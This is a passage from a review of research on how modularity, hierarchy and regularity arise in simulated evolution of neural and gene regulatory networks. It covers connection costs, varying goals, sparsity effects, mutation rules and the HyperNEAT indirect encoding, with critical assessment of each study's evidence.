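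The same problem affects experiments. Lipson observes that several standard test problems in evolutionary computation are themselves modular, regular or hierarchical, so algorithms that exploit those properties would be expected to do well on them. He recommends that researchers use problems without a built-in reward for modularity or hierarchy, and see whether such structure emerges from the search.

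## Simulated evolution of modular and hierarchical networks

Selection cannot favour modularity for a benefit that arrives only in later generations, so something else must produce the first modules. Biologists have proposed several causes, but these are hard to test in animals because, as Mengistu and colleagues point out, natural evolution is slow and nobody can yet vary the cost of a biological connection. In a simulation, researchers can vary this cost while holding everything else constant, and repeat thousands of generations of evolution dozens of times.

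Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, recount that simulated evolution with a constant goal usually produces non-modular networks. Even a population that starts with a modular network soon gains connections that raise its fitness and make the modules less distinct. Researchers have therefore looked for additional conditions that would produce modularity.

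### Goals that change but share sub-problems

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that networks evolved to be modular when their goal kept changing but always combined the same sub-problems. They called this modularly varying goals. One of their tasks, which later researchers adopted, uses a "retina" of eight pixels. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, and so do certain patterns on the right four. The goal switches between reporting whether there are objects on both sides and reporting whether there is an object on at least one side. The networks evolved a module for each sub-problem, and when the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules. Under a constant goal, the networks were not modular and adapted more slowly.

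A changing goal can remove a connection that a constant goal would leave in place. Suppose, for example, that a unit's output is ax + by and the correct output is always x. In one environment x and y are both 1, so any weights with a + b = 1 give the right answer, including a = b = ½. In another environment x = 1 and y = −1, so the weights must satisfy a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 work in both. A population that stays in the first environment can settle anywhere on the line a + b = 1, but one that moves back and forth does best near a = 1 and b = 0, where the unit has no connection to the irrelevant input y.

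In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later built an exactly solvable model of evolution under modularly varying goals. They used it to suggest why evolution can also be much faster under such goals than under a constant goal.

Random changes of goal do not produce modules. Modular changes have only a weak effect if they come too slowly, and modularity falls abruptly once they stop. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in a modular way. Later papers cite Parter, Kashtan and Alon's finding that bacterial species from more variable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But the metabolic networks of flies and mammals don't follow this pattern.

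Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, add a counterexample from development. The genes that divide a fruit fly's body into segments form a robust module and seem to do similar work across a wide range of species, so fluctuating demands on the fly's segments are unlikely to explain why the module survives.

### A cost for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a possible cause of modularity that does not require a changing environment. Long neural connections use energy and material, and they delay signals. If selection favours less wiring, modules might appear as a by-product. Clune and colleagues trace this idea to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, but nobody had tested it in evolving networks.

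The simulations used the retina task with a fixed goal, in which the network had to indicate whether both sides contained an object. Each network had eight inputs, three inner layers of up to eight, four and two units, and one output. Connections ran only from one layer to the next, and their weights could be −2, −1, 1 or 2. In each generation, the computer tested each of the 1,000 networks in the population on all 256 possible patterns and scored the percentage it got right. Each offspring had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection, the same chance of losing one, and smaller chances of a change to each weight and bias.

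In half of the runs, selection depended on performance alone. In the other half it also depended on connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. The computer placed the inner units to make this sum as small as possible. Clune and colleagues wanted performance to matter more than connection cost, so the algorithm considered cost in only a random quarter of its comparisons. In those comparisons, one network beat another only if it was no worse on either measure and better on at least one.

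They ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations and examined the best network from each run. For the last two rows of the table, they evolved more networks and moved them to a different task.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with perfect units for both the left and the right sub-problem | 0% | 39% |
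| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The separation of left from right is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the eight inputs were randomly assigned to one of two modules, the left four would be separated from the right four in only one of 128 networks. Geometry might have helped, since neighbouring pixels can connect to the same unit through short connections. To check this, the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs before each run. A connection cost still improved performance and raised Q to a median of 0.35. It also worked when it was based on the number of connections, regardless of their length.

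They also replaced each network's cost with a random number to test whether any second objective would have the same effect, and the random number did not. Making mutations that delete connections ten times as common as mutations that add them did not make the networks sparser or more modular.

Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of wiring cost and modularity (Q) to find out why selection for performance alone does not produce modules. They found perfect networks throughout this space, so selection for performance does not push a population towards the modular region, and the population tends to stay among the more numerous non-modular solutions. Among the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs, however, modularity rose as cost fell, so selection for lower wiring cost led to modules.

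### Why the modular networks adapted faster

To test adaptation, the researchers took 50 perfect networks from each treatment and changed the task, repeating the test 50 times for each network. They had needed 110 runs to collect 50 perfect "both sides" networks when connections had a cost, and 320 when they did not.

A median of three generations is very fast, but it is plausible because changing the bias of a single unit can switch the task. Suppose the output unit receives +1 from each side that has an object and −1 from each side that does not, with both weights equal to 1. Its total input is then positive only if both sides have an object when its bias is −1, and if at least one side does when its bias is +1. Two mutations of one step each can therefore turn the first task into the second. Each unit's bias had a 1 in 24 chance of mutating, and half of these mutations went up, so in a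 population of 1,000 about 20 offspring per generation would take a step in the right direction. A network that mixes left and right pixels in its first layer has no single unit where such a small change would switch the task.

The test does not isolate the effect of the modules. The connection cost still applied after the task changed, so the two groups differed in both their starting structure and their later selection. The networks evolved with that cost also had fewer connections to adjust. The new task recombined the old task's parts, which is the kind of change that left and right modules suit. Clune and colleagues accept this last point, writing that modularity helped "because the problem is modular".

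### A task without modules

Clune and colleagues also tried a task with no separate parts. The network had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Adding a connection cost produced a lower Q on this task than on the ordinary retina task, but still a much higher Q than selecting for performance alone.

One explanation is that Q tends to be higher in sparse networks whatever they do. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) showed this with random networks of ten units. Average Q was 0.278 in networks with 20 connections and 0.135 in those with 50, although neither group had been selected for modules. Random wiring always contains some chance clusters, which are easier to find in a sparse network, and the usual method reports the best division it can find. A network of real genes that controls the final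 development of B cells, a type of immune cell, has a Q of 0.381, compared with an average of 0.366 for random networks with the same pattern of connections.

Part of the difference in modularity on the retina task, 0.42 versus 0.18, therefore probably comes from sparse wiring. Clune and colleagues found that low-cost random networks tend to score higher for modularity, regardless of performance. The 56 per cent of runs that separated left from right are better evidence, because clusters formed by chance would seldom follow the boundary between the two halves of the task.

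The same pattern appeared in networks that had to compute five separate XORs. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Almost every run with a connection cost produced a separate module for each XOR, while almost none did without it.

### Learning new skills and keeping old ones

The retina networks had fixed weights throughout their lifetimes. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) asked whether a connection cost would also help networks that learn, in particular by reducing catastrophic forgetting.

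Each simulated animal lived for three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day it met each of the season's four foods once and had to eat the two nutritious ones and leave the two poisonous ones. The summer and winter foods were different, and the simulation randomly chose which were poisonous for each lifetime, so evolution could not build knowledge of which foods to eat into the genome. An animal that remembered through the winter which summer foods were nutritious would do well as soon as summer returned.

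The network had four inputs for the summer foods, four for the winter foods, and one each for reward and punishment. Its single output determined whether to eat. Evolution could turn some units into neuromodulators, which regulate how much other connections change in response to experience. In principle, this lets a network learn in one place without changing the rest of its connections.

After 20,000 generations, the median performance over 100 runs was 0.94 with a connection cost and 0.78 without. An animal that ate everything, or nothing, would score 0.5. Without neuromodulators, no network learned much, so the difference almost vanished, with scores of 0.72 and 0.70.

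To test whether memory explained the advantage, they evolved networks whose learned weights were reset to random values at every change of season. Networks with and without a connection cost then both scored 0.91. The resets raised the score of networks without a cost from 0.78, which suggests that old learning had been interfering with new learning. Networks with a cost fell from 0.94, so they had been using what they remembered. This is good evidence that a connection cost helped evolution deal with forgetting in this environment.

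The evidence that modularity was responsible is weaker. In 31 per cent of the runs with a connection cost, the reward and punishment inputs were in a different module from the food inputs, compared with 4 per cent of runs without one. Networks with this separation performed better (0.87 against 0.80). But it doesn't separate summer from winter, so it might improve learning in general rather than protect old memories in particular. The remaining networks with a connection cost had a median Q of only 0.25, against 0.20 for the networks evolved without one.

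The networks differed much more in their number of connections, with a median of 35.5 for those evolved with a cost and 82 for those evolved without one. Performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity, but the statistical evidence was stronger for sparsity. Ellefsen and colleagues favour modularity as the explanation but say they cannot rule out that sparsity itself reduces forgetting.

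Many networks without a connection cost never learned the foods of one or both seasons, so they had less to forget. The researchers therefore compared forgetting in only the best 50 runs from each group. The networks with a connection cost did not forget significantly fewer sets of foods, but they had learned more to begin with and forgot a smaller share of it.

These simulations all used separate inputs for the two seasons. Ellefsen and colleagues leave open whether a connection cost would still reduce interference if the two skills shared some inputs. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* (2017) takes a related approach, on the grounds that networks forget partly because they spread the information for each task over many units and connections.

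### Connection costs and hierarchy

Mengistu and colleagues gave their networks a hierarchical task with eight inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step applies AND to four pairs of neighbouring inputs, giving 1 only when both inputs in a pair are 1. Two XORs then reduce the four results to two, and a final AND gives the answer. For example, the inputs 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 become 0 1 0 1, then 1 1, and finally 1. The researchers rewarded only the final answer, so a network could solve the task without following these steps.

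They compared 30 runs with a connection cost and 30 without, each lasting 25,000 generations. Their main hierarchy score was the one based on unequal influence among the units. It considers only which connections exist and ignores their weights, because a small change in input can make a unit switch. They counted a sub-problem as solved if some threshold on the output of a unit, or of a group of units in one layer, separated every true case from every false one.

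Networks evolved with and without a connection cost ended with similar performance, but those with the cost reached it sooner. They were also significantly more hierarchical and modular, and solved more of the sub-problems. Networks without the cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. A connection cost also increased hierarchy on two other logic problems, in networks with more than one output, and in networks whose connections could skip layers. A different measure of hierarchy gave the same result.

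The networks with a cost also adapted faster when the task changed. In each of three experiments, the researchers took 30 perfect networks from each group and used each one to start 30 new runs on a second hierarchical problem that shared some sub-problems with the first. Part of the benefit may come from keeping the same layout while changing what its parts do. Mengistu and colleagues note that a module for XOR can quickly become one for its opposite, which is true when the two inputs are equal.

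Hierarchy and modularity were strongly correlated (0.92) across the evolved networks, so the connection cost might have produced modules directly and hierarchy only as a side effect. To separate the two, the researchers added a treatment that selected for good performance, low connection cost and low modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, but they were still more hierarchical, solved more sub-problems, and adapted faster to a new task. A further search found networks with the same modularity and widely different hierarchy scores, and vice versa.

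This control shows that the benefit does not depend on a high Q. But the networks in this treatment still evolved under a penalty for connections, so hierarchy was not the only difference between them and the networks evolved for performance alone. The paper's caveat that sparsity may explain some or all of the faster adaptation therefore still applies.

Sparse wiring also affects the hierarchy score itself. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolving them or testing them on any task. Those with fewer connections tended to score higher for hierarchy. As with Q, some of the difference between the evolved groups would probably appear even if the networks did nothing useful. The count of solved sub-problems is better evidence because it depends on what the units compute.

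### Specialised gene activity

Modules can also evolve under a constant goal without a connection cost. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. Cells in different parts of a body have the same genes but need different patterns of gene activity. A network that already produces one pattern may therefore come under selection to also produce a second from different initial conditions.

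The simulated networks had ten genes. They evolved for 500 generations to produce one pattern, then for another 1,500 to produce both that pattern and a second one. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had to switch. If a gene that should stay constant depends heavily on genes that switch, it will tend to switch too. Mutations that cut the links between the two groups therefore bring an immediate benefit, and selection can favour them without any change in the environment.

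Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to match the two groups of genes. In a longer experiment, it stayed high for at least 10,000 generations. Adding a third pattern raised it further. Modularity did not rise when all ten genes had to switch, which fits the explanation, since there was no constant group to protect. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Structural Modularity in Robot Neural Network Controllers*, Bongard (2011) obtained modules in a comparable way, by selecting robot controllers that settled into stable states corresponding to successful behaviour.

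Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, re-examined the gene-network problem and found that the result depended on the evolutionary algorithm used. When they ran it with a standard algorithm, modularity fell after they added the second pattern. This algorithm copied the ten best networks unchanged into each generation and chose parents through small contests, both of which make the search greedier. When they removed these features, modularity rose again.

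The results also depended on how the researchers measured fitness, which was based on a network's ability to return to the right pattern after random disturbances. Modules could emerge if the researchers drew new disturbances in every generation, but evolved far more rarely if they kept the same set throughout a run. With a fixed set, the populations seemed to get stuck on plateaus where neighbouring networks were equally fit. New disturbances made fitness fluctuate, which helped the populations escape.

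Modular networks did not take over even in favourable conditions. Qin and colleagues compared the fittest of the highly modular networks in each run with the least modular of the fittest networks. The highly modular networks had an average Q of 0.50 and fitness of 0.948. The less modular networks had an average Q of 0.17 and were very slightly fitter, at 0.950. With 15 genes and seven target patterns, the less modular networks had a larger advantage, 0.942 to 0.910.

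Qin and colleagues then took 40 of the less modular networks and deleted every connection between the two intended modules, which raised fitness in 24 of them. Evolution had therefore often missed better and more modular networks that were only a few deletions away, even though the mutation rule favoured deletions at that point. They could not fully explain why. They still think the original study successfully demonstrated that modules can arise without cyclic changes in the environment, but they consider the problem a poor benchmark for comparing algorithms.

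*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) used a model of hosts and parasites in which the target patterns alternated and the strengths of gene interactions varied continuously. Again, modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest between host and parasite. So specialisation can produce modules, but whether it does depends on details of the simulation that have no obvious counterpart in nature.

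### How mutations change the strength of a connection

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, looked for a cause of modularity in how mutations change a network's weights. Most simulations mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplying it by a random number is more realistic, because mutations change the binding energy between molecules by roughly additive amounts, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy.

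Their simplest test required two weights to add up to 1, like a and b in the first environment of the earlier example. With additive mutations, the population spread out along the line a + b = 1. With multiplicative mutations, it gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one connection has almost disappeared. Multiplying a weight close to zero by a number near 1 changes it very little, so once a weight is small it tends to stay small.

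They then evolved networks with two layers of connections, described by matrices A and B, whose product had to equal a goal matrix G. Infinitely many pairs of matrices satisfy this, but with multiplicative mutations the population evolved pairs with as many near-zero entries as possible. For a three-by-three goal without zeros, six of the 18 entries in A and B were near zero. These networks were sparse but not modular, because every output in the goal depended on every input. When the goal consisted of separate blocks, A and B evolved the same blocks. Additive mutations generally produced neither sparsity nor modules.

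In this model, the mutation rule makes the network sparse, and whether the sparse network is modular depends on the task. The model has no connection cost, and its goal never changes. The result also fits the retina networks, where a connection cost gave a higher Q on the task with two halves than on the task without separate parts.

### Noise and fault tolerance

Modules might also evolve because they limit the damage from noise. If random faults can spread along every connection, a network with few links between its parts will confine many faults to the part where they began. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists a version of this idea among the causes of modularity that simulations have demonstrated. In that simulation, Høverstad (2011) obtained modules by making the translation from genes to network noisy. In a related case without evolution, Qian, Liang and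 Fiete's trained networks formed separate channels when noise increased with each unit's activity.

Espinosa-Soto tested noise in the gene-network problem by giving each gene a chance of starting in the wrong state. Modularity increased more when this chance was higher. The networks had about 30 connections at every noise level, so the effect did not come from sparser wiring. But modularity also increased without noise, so in these networks noise strengthened an effect that selection for two patterns was already producing.

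Espinosa-Soto suggests that this happens because a link between two groups of genes may be harmful only in some network states. More noise makes the network pass through more states, which exposes more of the harmful links to selection.

### Separating sparsity from modularity

Espinosa-Soto's main question was whether sparsity could account for modularity. To remove the bias in Q, he compared each network with 1,000 random ones that had the same number of connections per gene. His normalised score is

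(Q − average Q of the random networks) / their standard deviation,

so a network that is only as modular as its sparsity would lead us to expect scores zero.

He first applied this to 12 gene networks that other researchers had reconstructed from experiments on plants and animals. All 12 scored above zero. If sparsity were the whole explanation, each would be about equally likely to score above or below zero, and the chance of 12 positive scores would be 1 in 4,096. The excess ranged from slight, with a score of 0.4 for the B-cell network, to very large, with a score of 11.3 for a network that guides the early development of sea urchins.

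He then repeated the experiment with two patterns of gene activity at different connection densities. Ten genes can have 100 possible connections, and he adjusted the mutation rule so that networks would have between 20 and 70. This time he scored how well the connections matched the two groups of genes he had defined in advance. After selection for the second pattern, the average score rose from −0.14 to 2.57 at about 30 connections, and from 0.07 to 1.29 at about 70. The networks did not lose connections, so modularity can evolve in dense networks, though it evolves further in sparse ones.

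Espinosa-Soto also lowered the expected number of connections from 40 to 20 halfway through simulations in which networks had to produce only one pattern, and the normalised modularity score did not rise. He concluded that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity in these networks, but that it amplifies the effect of selection that already favours modularity.

This answers the question of origin for one kind of simulated network. Mengistu and colleagues caution that modular or hierarchical networks may adapt faster because they have fewer connections to adjust, rather than because of their structure. Testing this requires comparing how quickly networks with the same number of connections but different modularity adapt to a new task. Mengistu and colleagues evolved both modular and non-modular networks with a connection cost, but they compared the adaptation of the non-modular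 ones with that of networks evolved without the cost.

Espinosa-Soto's results give some reason to take the sparsity explanation seriously. At the lowest density, 485 of 500 populations reached the fitness threshold, compared with only 293 at the highest. But the sparse networks were also more modular, so this difference is not decisive. These experiments rule out sparsity as the sole origin of modules, but not as the source of their apparent benefit.

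### From eight inputs to brains

Some researchers apply these findings to brains. *Network architectures supporting learnability* (2020) cites this work for the claim that hierarchical modularity "arises naturally" in systems that evolve under pressure to save wiring, then discusses the human brain. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) presents the retina experiment as a case study of how simulation can challenge an accepted view.

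Before 2013, the leading explanations of modularity relied on changing environments or on selection for evolvability. The retina experiment showed that neither is necessary, at least in a small network. A connection cost could produce the first modules before there was any advantage in adapting quickly. Clune and colleagues suggest that selection for evolvability could then increase this modularity. In their simulations, a connection cost combined with modularly varying goals produced more modularity than a connection cost alone.

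Whether wiring costs had this effect in real brains depends partly on how strongly natural selection favours low wiring costs relative to good performance, which the simulations do not measure. The retina results held when the algorithm considered cost in anything from a quarter of its comparisons to all of them, but nobody knows where an animal would fall in that range. Mengistu and colleagues describe the strength of such selection as an open question. Brains also face pressures that the model leaves out, such as the need to send some signals quickly over long distances.

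The tasks are a larger limitation. The retina task has two halves that a network can solve separately, and researchers designed the AND-XOR-AND problem to have levels. A network with few connections that solves either task will tend to reproduce the task's parts. We do not know whether seeing, walking or finding a mate can be divided this way. If not, a connection cost might still make a brain sparse, and so raise its Q, without giving its modules separate functions. Mengistu and colleagues note that their tests covered variants of only one class of problem and leave non-hierarchical problems for future work.

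The evidence on adaptation has the same limitation, because the new task in both the retina and the AND-XOR-AND experiments reused parts or levels of the old one. A fairer test of general adaptability would include new tasks whose parts don't match the old modules.

The simulated networks are also very small. The retina network had at most 106 connections, and its genome specified each one separately. An animal's genome cannot do this for a brain with billions of neurons, so it has to reuse the same instructions in many places. Other experiments have combined a connection cost with genomes that reuse information, and Mengistu and colleagues report that the resulting networks are modular and regular.

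## Simulated evolution of regular networks

The human genome has about three billion letters, which can store roughly six billion bits. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome could not hold even one bit for each of them. Some neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The retina networks' genomes use a direct encoding, with a separate entry for each connection. In an indirect encoding, one piece of genetic information affects many parts of the organism. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) describes a common belief that the developmental process linking genes to nervous systems is one key to evolving animal-like networks, because it lets evolution produce large, regular ones.

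Early indirect encodings either rewrote strings of symbols according to rules, as a grammar does, or simulated the chemistry of a growing embryo. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* (Clune, 2010) points out that a slight change to a rewriting rule can transform the whole organism, which makes gradual improvement difficult, and that simulating chemistry takes a lot of computation.

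### HyperNEAT

In an embryo, cells use chemical gradients to establish where they are, and their position helps to determine what they become. HyperNEAT, which Gauci and Stanley (2007) introduced in *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities*, skips the chemistry and gives every artificial neuron a set of coordinates from the start. An evolved function f takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them:

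w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

The computer applies f to every possible pair of neurons and leaves out any connection whose weight is close to zero. The genome contains only f, however many connections the finished network has. Because f has four inputs, its output forms a pattern in a four-dimensional hypercube. The method is called HyperNEAT after this hypercube and NEAT, the older algorithm that evolves f.

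The function f is itself a small network, but its units apply various mathematical functions, such as a sine wave or the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. NEAT starts with very simple versions of f, and mutations gradually add units and links. It also makes each new design compete mainly with similar ones, so that evolution has time to improve it.

For example, suppose that the neurons in two layers lie along a line, and that the weight depends only on the distance between them: w = exp(−(x₂ − x₁)²). Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, work out the weights for a target neuron at position 0. Extending their example to three targets gives nine weights:

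| | Source at −1 | Source at 0 | Source at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at −1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Target at 0 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Target at 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 |

The wiring is symmetric, and every neuron connects most strongly to the one opposite it. The same formula would generate a million weights for two layers of 1,000 neurons. A mutation that halves the distance before the Gaussian is applied would raise every weight of 0.37 to 0.78, so all the neurons would receive stronger input from farther away at once.

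A periodic function makes the weights repeat. If w = sin(πx₁/2), the weights from sources at positions x₁ = 0 to 7 are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1. Adding x₁/10 changes them to 0, 1.1, 0.2, −0.7, 0.4, 1.5, 0.6, −0.3. The rise and fall still repeats, but the second copy differs from the first. Gauci and Stanley call this repetition with variation and compare it to the columns of cells that recur across the cortex.

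A function of position can also wire a network larger than the one it evolved in. Gauci and Stanley evolved f on a simple visual task and then applied it to denser grids of neurons, without evolving it further. The largest network had more than eight million connections and still performed the task. However, the task depended on a regularity that held across the whole visual field, so the number of connections doesn't measure how complicated a computation the method can discover.

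### Three tasks with adjustable regularity

Researchers had already found that indirect encodings often beat direct ones, but their tasks were either highly regular or of unclear regularity. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) varied the regularity of three tasks and compared HyperNEAT with a direct encoding. The direct encoding used the same evolutionary algorithm and neurons but evolved each weight separately.

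In the "target weights" task, evolution had to reproduce a given set of 81 weights. The researchers varied the share of these weights that had the same value, from none to all, and chose the rest at random. After 100 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead whenever at least 60 per cent of the weights were the same. After 1,000 generations, it was ahead only when all of them were. The two methods were level at 90 per cent, and the direct encoding was ahead on all the less regular versions.

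HyperNEAT quickly found the repeated value but could not produce the exceptions. In the 90 per cent version, only about eight weights differed from the repeated value, yet hundreds more generations of evolution brought little progress. The direct encoding did equally well at every level of regularity because it had to find each weight separately.

The "bit mirroring" task had a seven-by-seven grid of inputs and a matching grid of outputs. Each input had to pass its value to one particular output and no other, which meant keeping 49 of the 2,401 possible connections and switching off the rest. In the most regular version, each input's target was directly opposite it, and HyperNEAT found a perfect solution in eight of ten runs. The researchers then moved more and more of the targets to random columns, and later to random rows as well. HyperNEAT benefited from column or row regularity only when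 more than half of the targets had it.

Even when all the targets were in random places, HyperNEAT outperformed the direct encoding on this grid. Clune and colleagues attribute this to a remaining regularity, since every input needs one active connection and 48 inactive ones. They tested this by varying the grid's size, because a smaller grid repeats the pattern fewer times. HyperNEAT's advantage shrank and then disappeared as the grid got smaller. But a smaller grid also gives the direct encoding far fewer weights to find, since an eight-by-eight grid has 4,096 possible connections and a three-by-three grid has 81. The result doesn't separate the effect of regularity from that of size.

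The most realistic task was to make a simulated four-legged robot run as far as possible in six seconds. The network had 60 neurons and 800 connections and controlled 12 joints. To make the task less regular, the researchers gave some joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. They also ran ordinary NEAT, a direct encoding that can add neurons, as a second comparison.

| Task | Most regular version | Least regular version |
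|---|---|---|
| Target weights | HyperNEAT ahead | Direct encoding ahead |
| Bit mirroring, seven-by-seven grid | HyperNEAT ahead | HyperNEAT ahead |
| Four-legged robot | HyperNEAT ahead of both direct encodings | Both direct encodings ahead, but only ordinary NEAT significantly |

HyperNEAT's lead on the robot task was highly significant with zero or one faulty joint. With eight faulty joints, the direct encoding with a fixed number of neurons did significantly better than HyperNEAT. The errors in these joints are small for a leg that can swing through 180 degrees, so HyperNEAT lost its advantage on a task that most people would still call regular.

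### Regular wiring and coordinated movement

The robots' movements differed more than the distances suggest. With no faulty joints, all 50 HyperNEAT runs produced a regular gait. Most of these robots bounded with all four legs together, and some moved three legs together and the fourth in the opposite phase, much like a gallop. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped or cartwheeled, although a few of the best ran in a coordinated way. Without the six-second limit, only the HyperNEAT robots lasted more than six seconds on average before falling.

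Some HyperNEAT genomes specified 800 connections with as few as 26 links. A standard file-compression program also shrank the HyperNEAT networks more than the directly encoded ones. Genomes tended to grow as the tasks became less regular, but the trend was statistically significant only in bit mirroring, where the correlation was 0.91.

HyperNEAT may have done well partly because it had fewer numbers to search through, but it also needs coordinates in which related parts of the task have related positions. When Clune and his co-workers scrambled the coordinates of the robot network's neurons in an earlier experiment, HyperNEAT did worse and needed larger genomes, even though it was still evolving a small function.

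The researchers supplied those coordinates, and their choices influenced the results. In 23 of the 25 runs that produced a gait with one leg out of phase, that leg came last in the order the researchers had chosen. When they changed the order, a different leg was usually out of phase. They present this as a way to build knowledge about a task into the search. It also means that HyperNEAT did not produce all of the robot's regularity by itself.

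### Rules with exceptions

Clune and colleagues also tested a method called HybrID, in which HyperNEAT first evolves a regular pattern of weights. It then switches to a direct encoding, so that later mutations can adjust each weight separately. HybrID matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and outperformed it on problems with some irregularity.

In the target-weights experiments in Clune's dissertation, HybrID switched encodings after 100 generations. In the early generations after the switch, it did better than both HyperNEAT and the direct encoding on versions with a strong pattern and a few exceptions. On the robot task, it beat HyperNEAT at every level of regularity, and its lead generally grew with the number of faulty joints. These cases matter most if *Data from: Improving HybrID* (2018) is right that most real-world problems are mostly regular with some irregularities.

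After the switch, however, the genome of the robot's controller must list all 800 weights, and one mutation can no longer change many of them together. An animal's genome is too small to list every connection in its brain. Clune and colleagues suggest that learning during an animal's lifetime might do the fine-tuning instead, with genes providing a regular starting pattern and experience adding the exceptions. HybrID has no learning, so it doesn't test this idea.

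### Are the tasks too easy?

Van den Berg and Whiteson (2013), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT*, asked how complicated the evolved function f has to be to solve several tasks on which HyperNEAT had succeeded. They found that f never needed more than one hidden unit (a unit between its inputs and its output), and that the tasks required only "trivial regular patterns". When they made the tasks harder, HyperNEAT's performance fell quickly, and it failed on every variant that needed a more complex solution.

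Van den Berg and Whiteson trace the difficulty to "fracture", roughly meaning that the right response changes abruptly from one situation to the next. Even modest fracture required quite complex versions of f, which HyperNEAT had trouble finding. They suggest that irregularity is an extreme form of fracture. If so, HyperNEAT's weaknesses are more serious than the experiments on irregular tasks had indicated.

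This criticism applies to HyperNEAT as a search method, and regularity could still be valuable in networks that some other process produces. But it weakens the argument from HyperNEAT to brains. The experiments show that evolution can easily find a simple pattern and repeat it across a large network, but they give much less reason to think that it could find the elaborate, varied patterns of an animal's nervous system this way.

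### Regularity without modularity

A regular network need not be modular. The weights exp(−(x₂ − x₁)²) follow a simple rule, but none is exactly zero, so every source connects to every target.

In *Investigating whether hyperNEAT produces modular neural networks*, Clune, Beckmann and colleagues (2010) found that HyperNEAT did not evolve modules on problems where modules should have helped, including the retina task. Imposing modularity by removing connections between the left and right sides improved performance. Two techniques meant to encourage modules had no such effect. In his dissertation, Clune reports that HyperNEAT did evolve a modular network for a simplified version of the retina task, so the encoding can represent modules even though evolution seldom finds them.

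Verbancsics and Stanley thought the problem was that a single output of f determined both the strength of a connection and whether it existed. To remove a connection, evolution had to push its weight towards zero, which could distort the pattern of the remaining weights. They added a second output that determined only whether a connection existed. In some experiments they also started evolution with functions that favoured connections between nearby neurons.

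They tested the changes on a version of the retina task with two outputs, one for judging the left side and one for the right. Each method had 100 runs of 5,000 generations.

| Method | Runs with a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| Standard HyperNEAT, low or high cut-off for weak connections | 2% or 12% |
| Standard HyperNEAT, weights initially favour short connections | 0% |
| Separate output for the existence of connections | 12% |
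| Separate output, initially favours short connections in every direction | 67% |
| Separate output, initially favours short connections from left to right | 91% |

The separate output helped only when combined with a preference for short connections, and that preference did not help standard HyperNEAT by itself. In 85 per cent of the runs with the most successful method, no connection crossed between the left and right sides.

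That method started with a strong hint, because the task divides into left and right halves. The 67 per cent success rate without this hint is better evidence that a general preference for short connections can lead to modules. Even so, the researchers had placed the neurons so that each half of the task occupied its own side of the network. Short connections would be less useful if the parts of a task were mixed together in space.

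Huizinga, Clune and Mouret (2014), in *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular*, instead used a connection cost, as in the earlier experiments with direct encodings. Adding the cost to HyperNEAT made the networks significantly more modular, more regular and better at their tasks. They also outperformed networks from a version of HyperNEAT designed to encourage modularity. A connection cost and a compact genome can therefore work together, but the tasks had repeated or symmetric sub-problems. Such tasks suit a genome that reuses its instructions, because the same solution works for each sub-problem.

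### When the modules have to differ

If two modules have different jobs, the coupling that comes with reuse can be a disadvantage. The network may be modular even though the map from genes to traits is not, so that a mutation that improves the left module also changes the right one.

Huizinga, Mouret and Clune (2016), in *Does Aligning Phenotypic and Genotypic Modularity Improve the Evolution of Neural Networks?*, studied this problem with a retina task in which networks had to recognise different sets of objects on the left and right sides. A connection cost on the network no longer improved performance, and neither did a cost on the links within the genome. The researchers suggest that even if evolution separated the two sides, it could not then improve them without introducing irregularities that joined them again.

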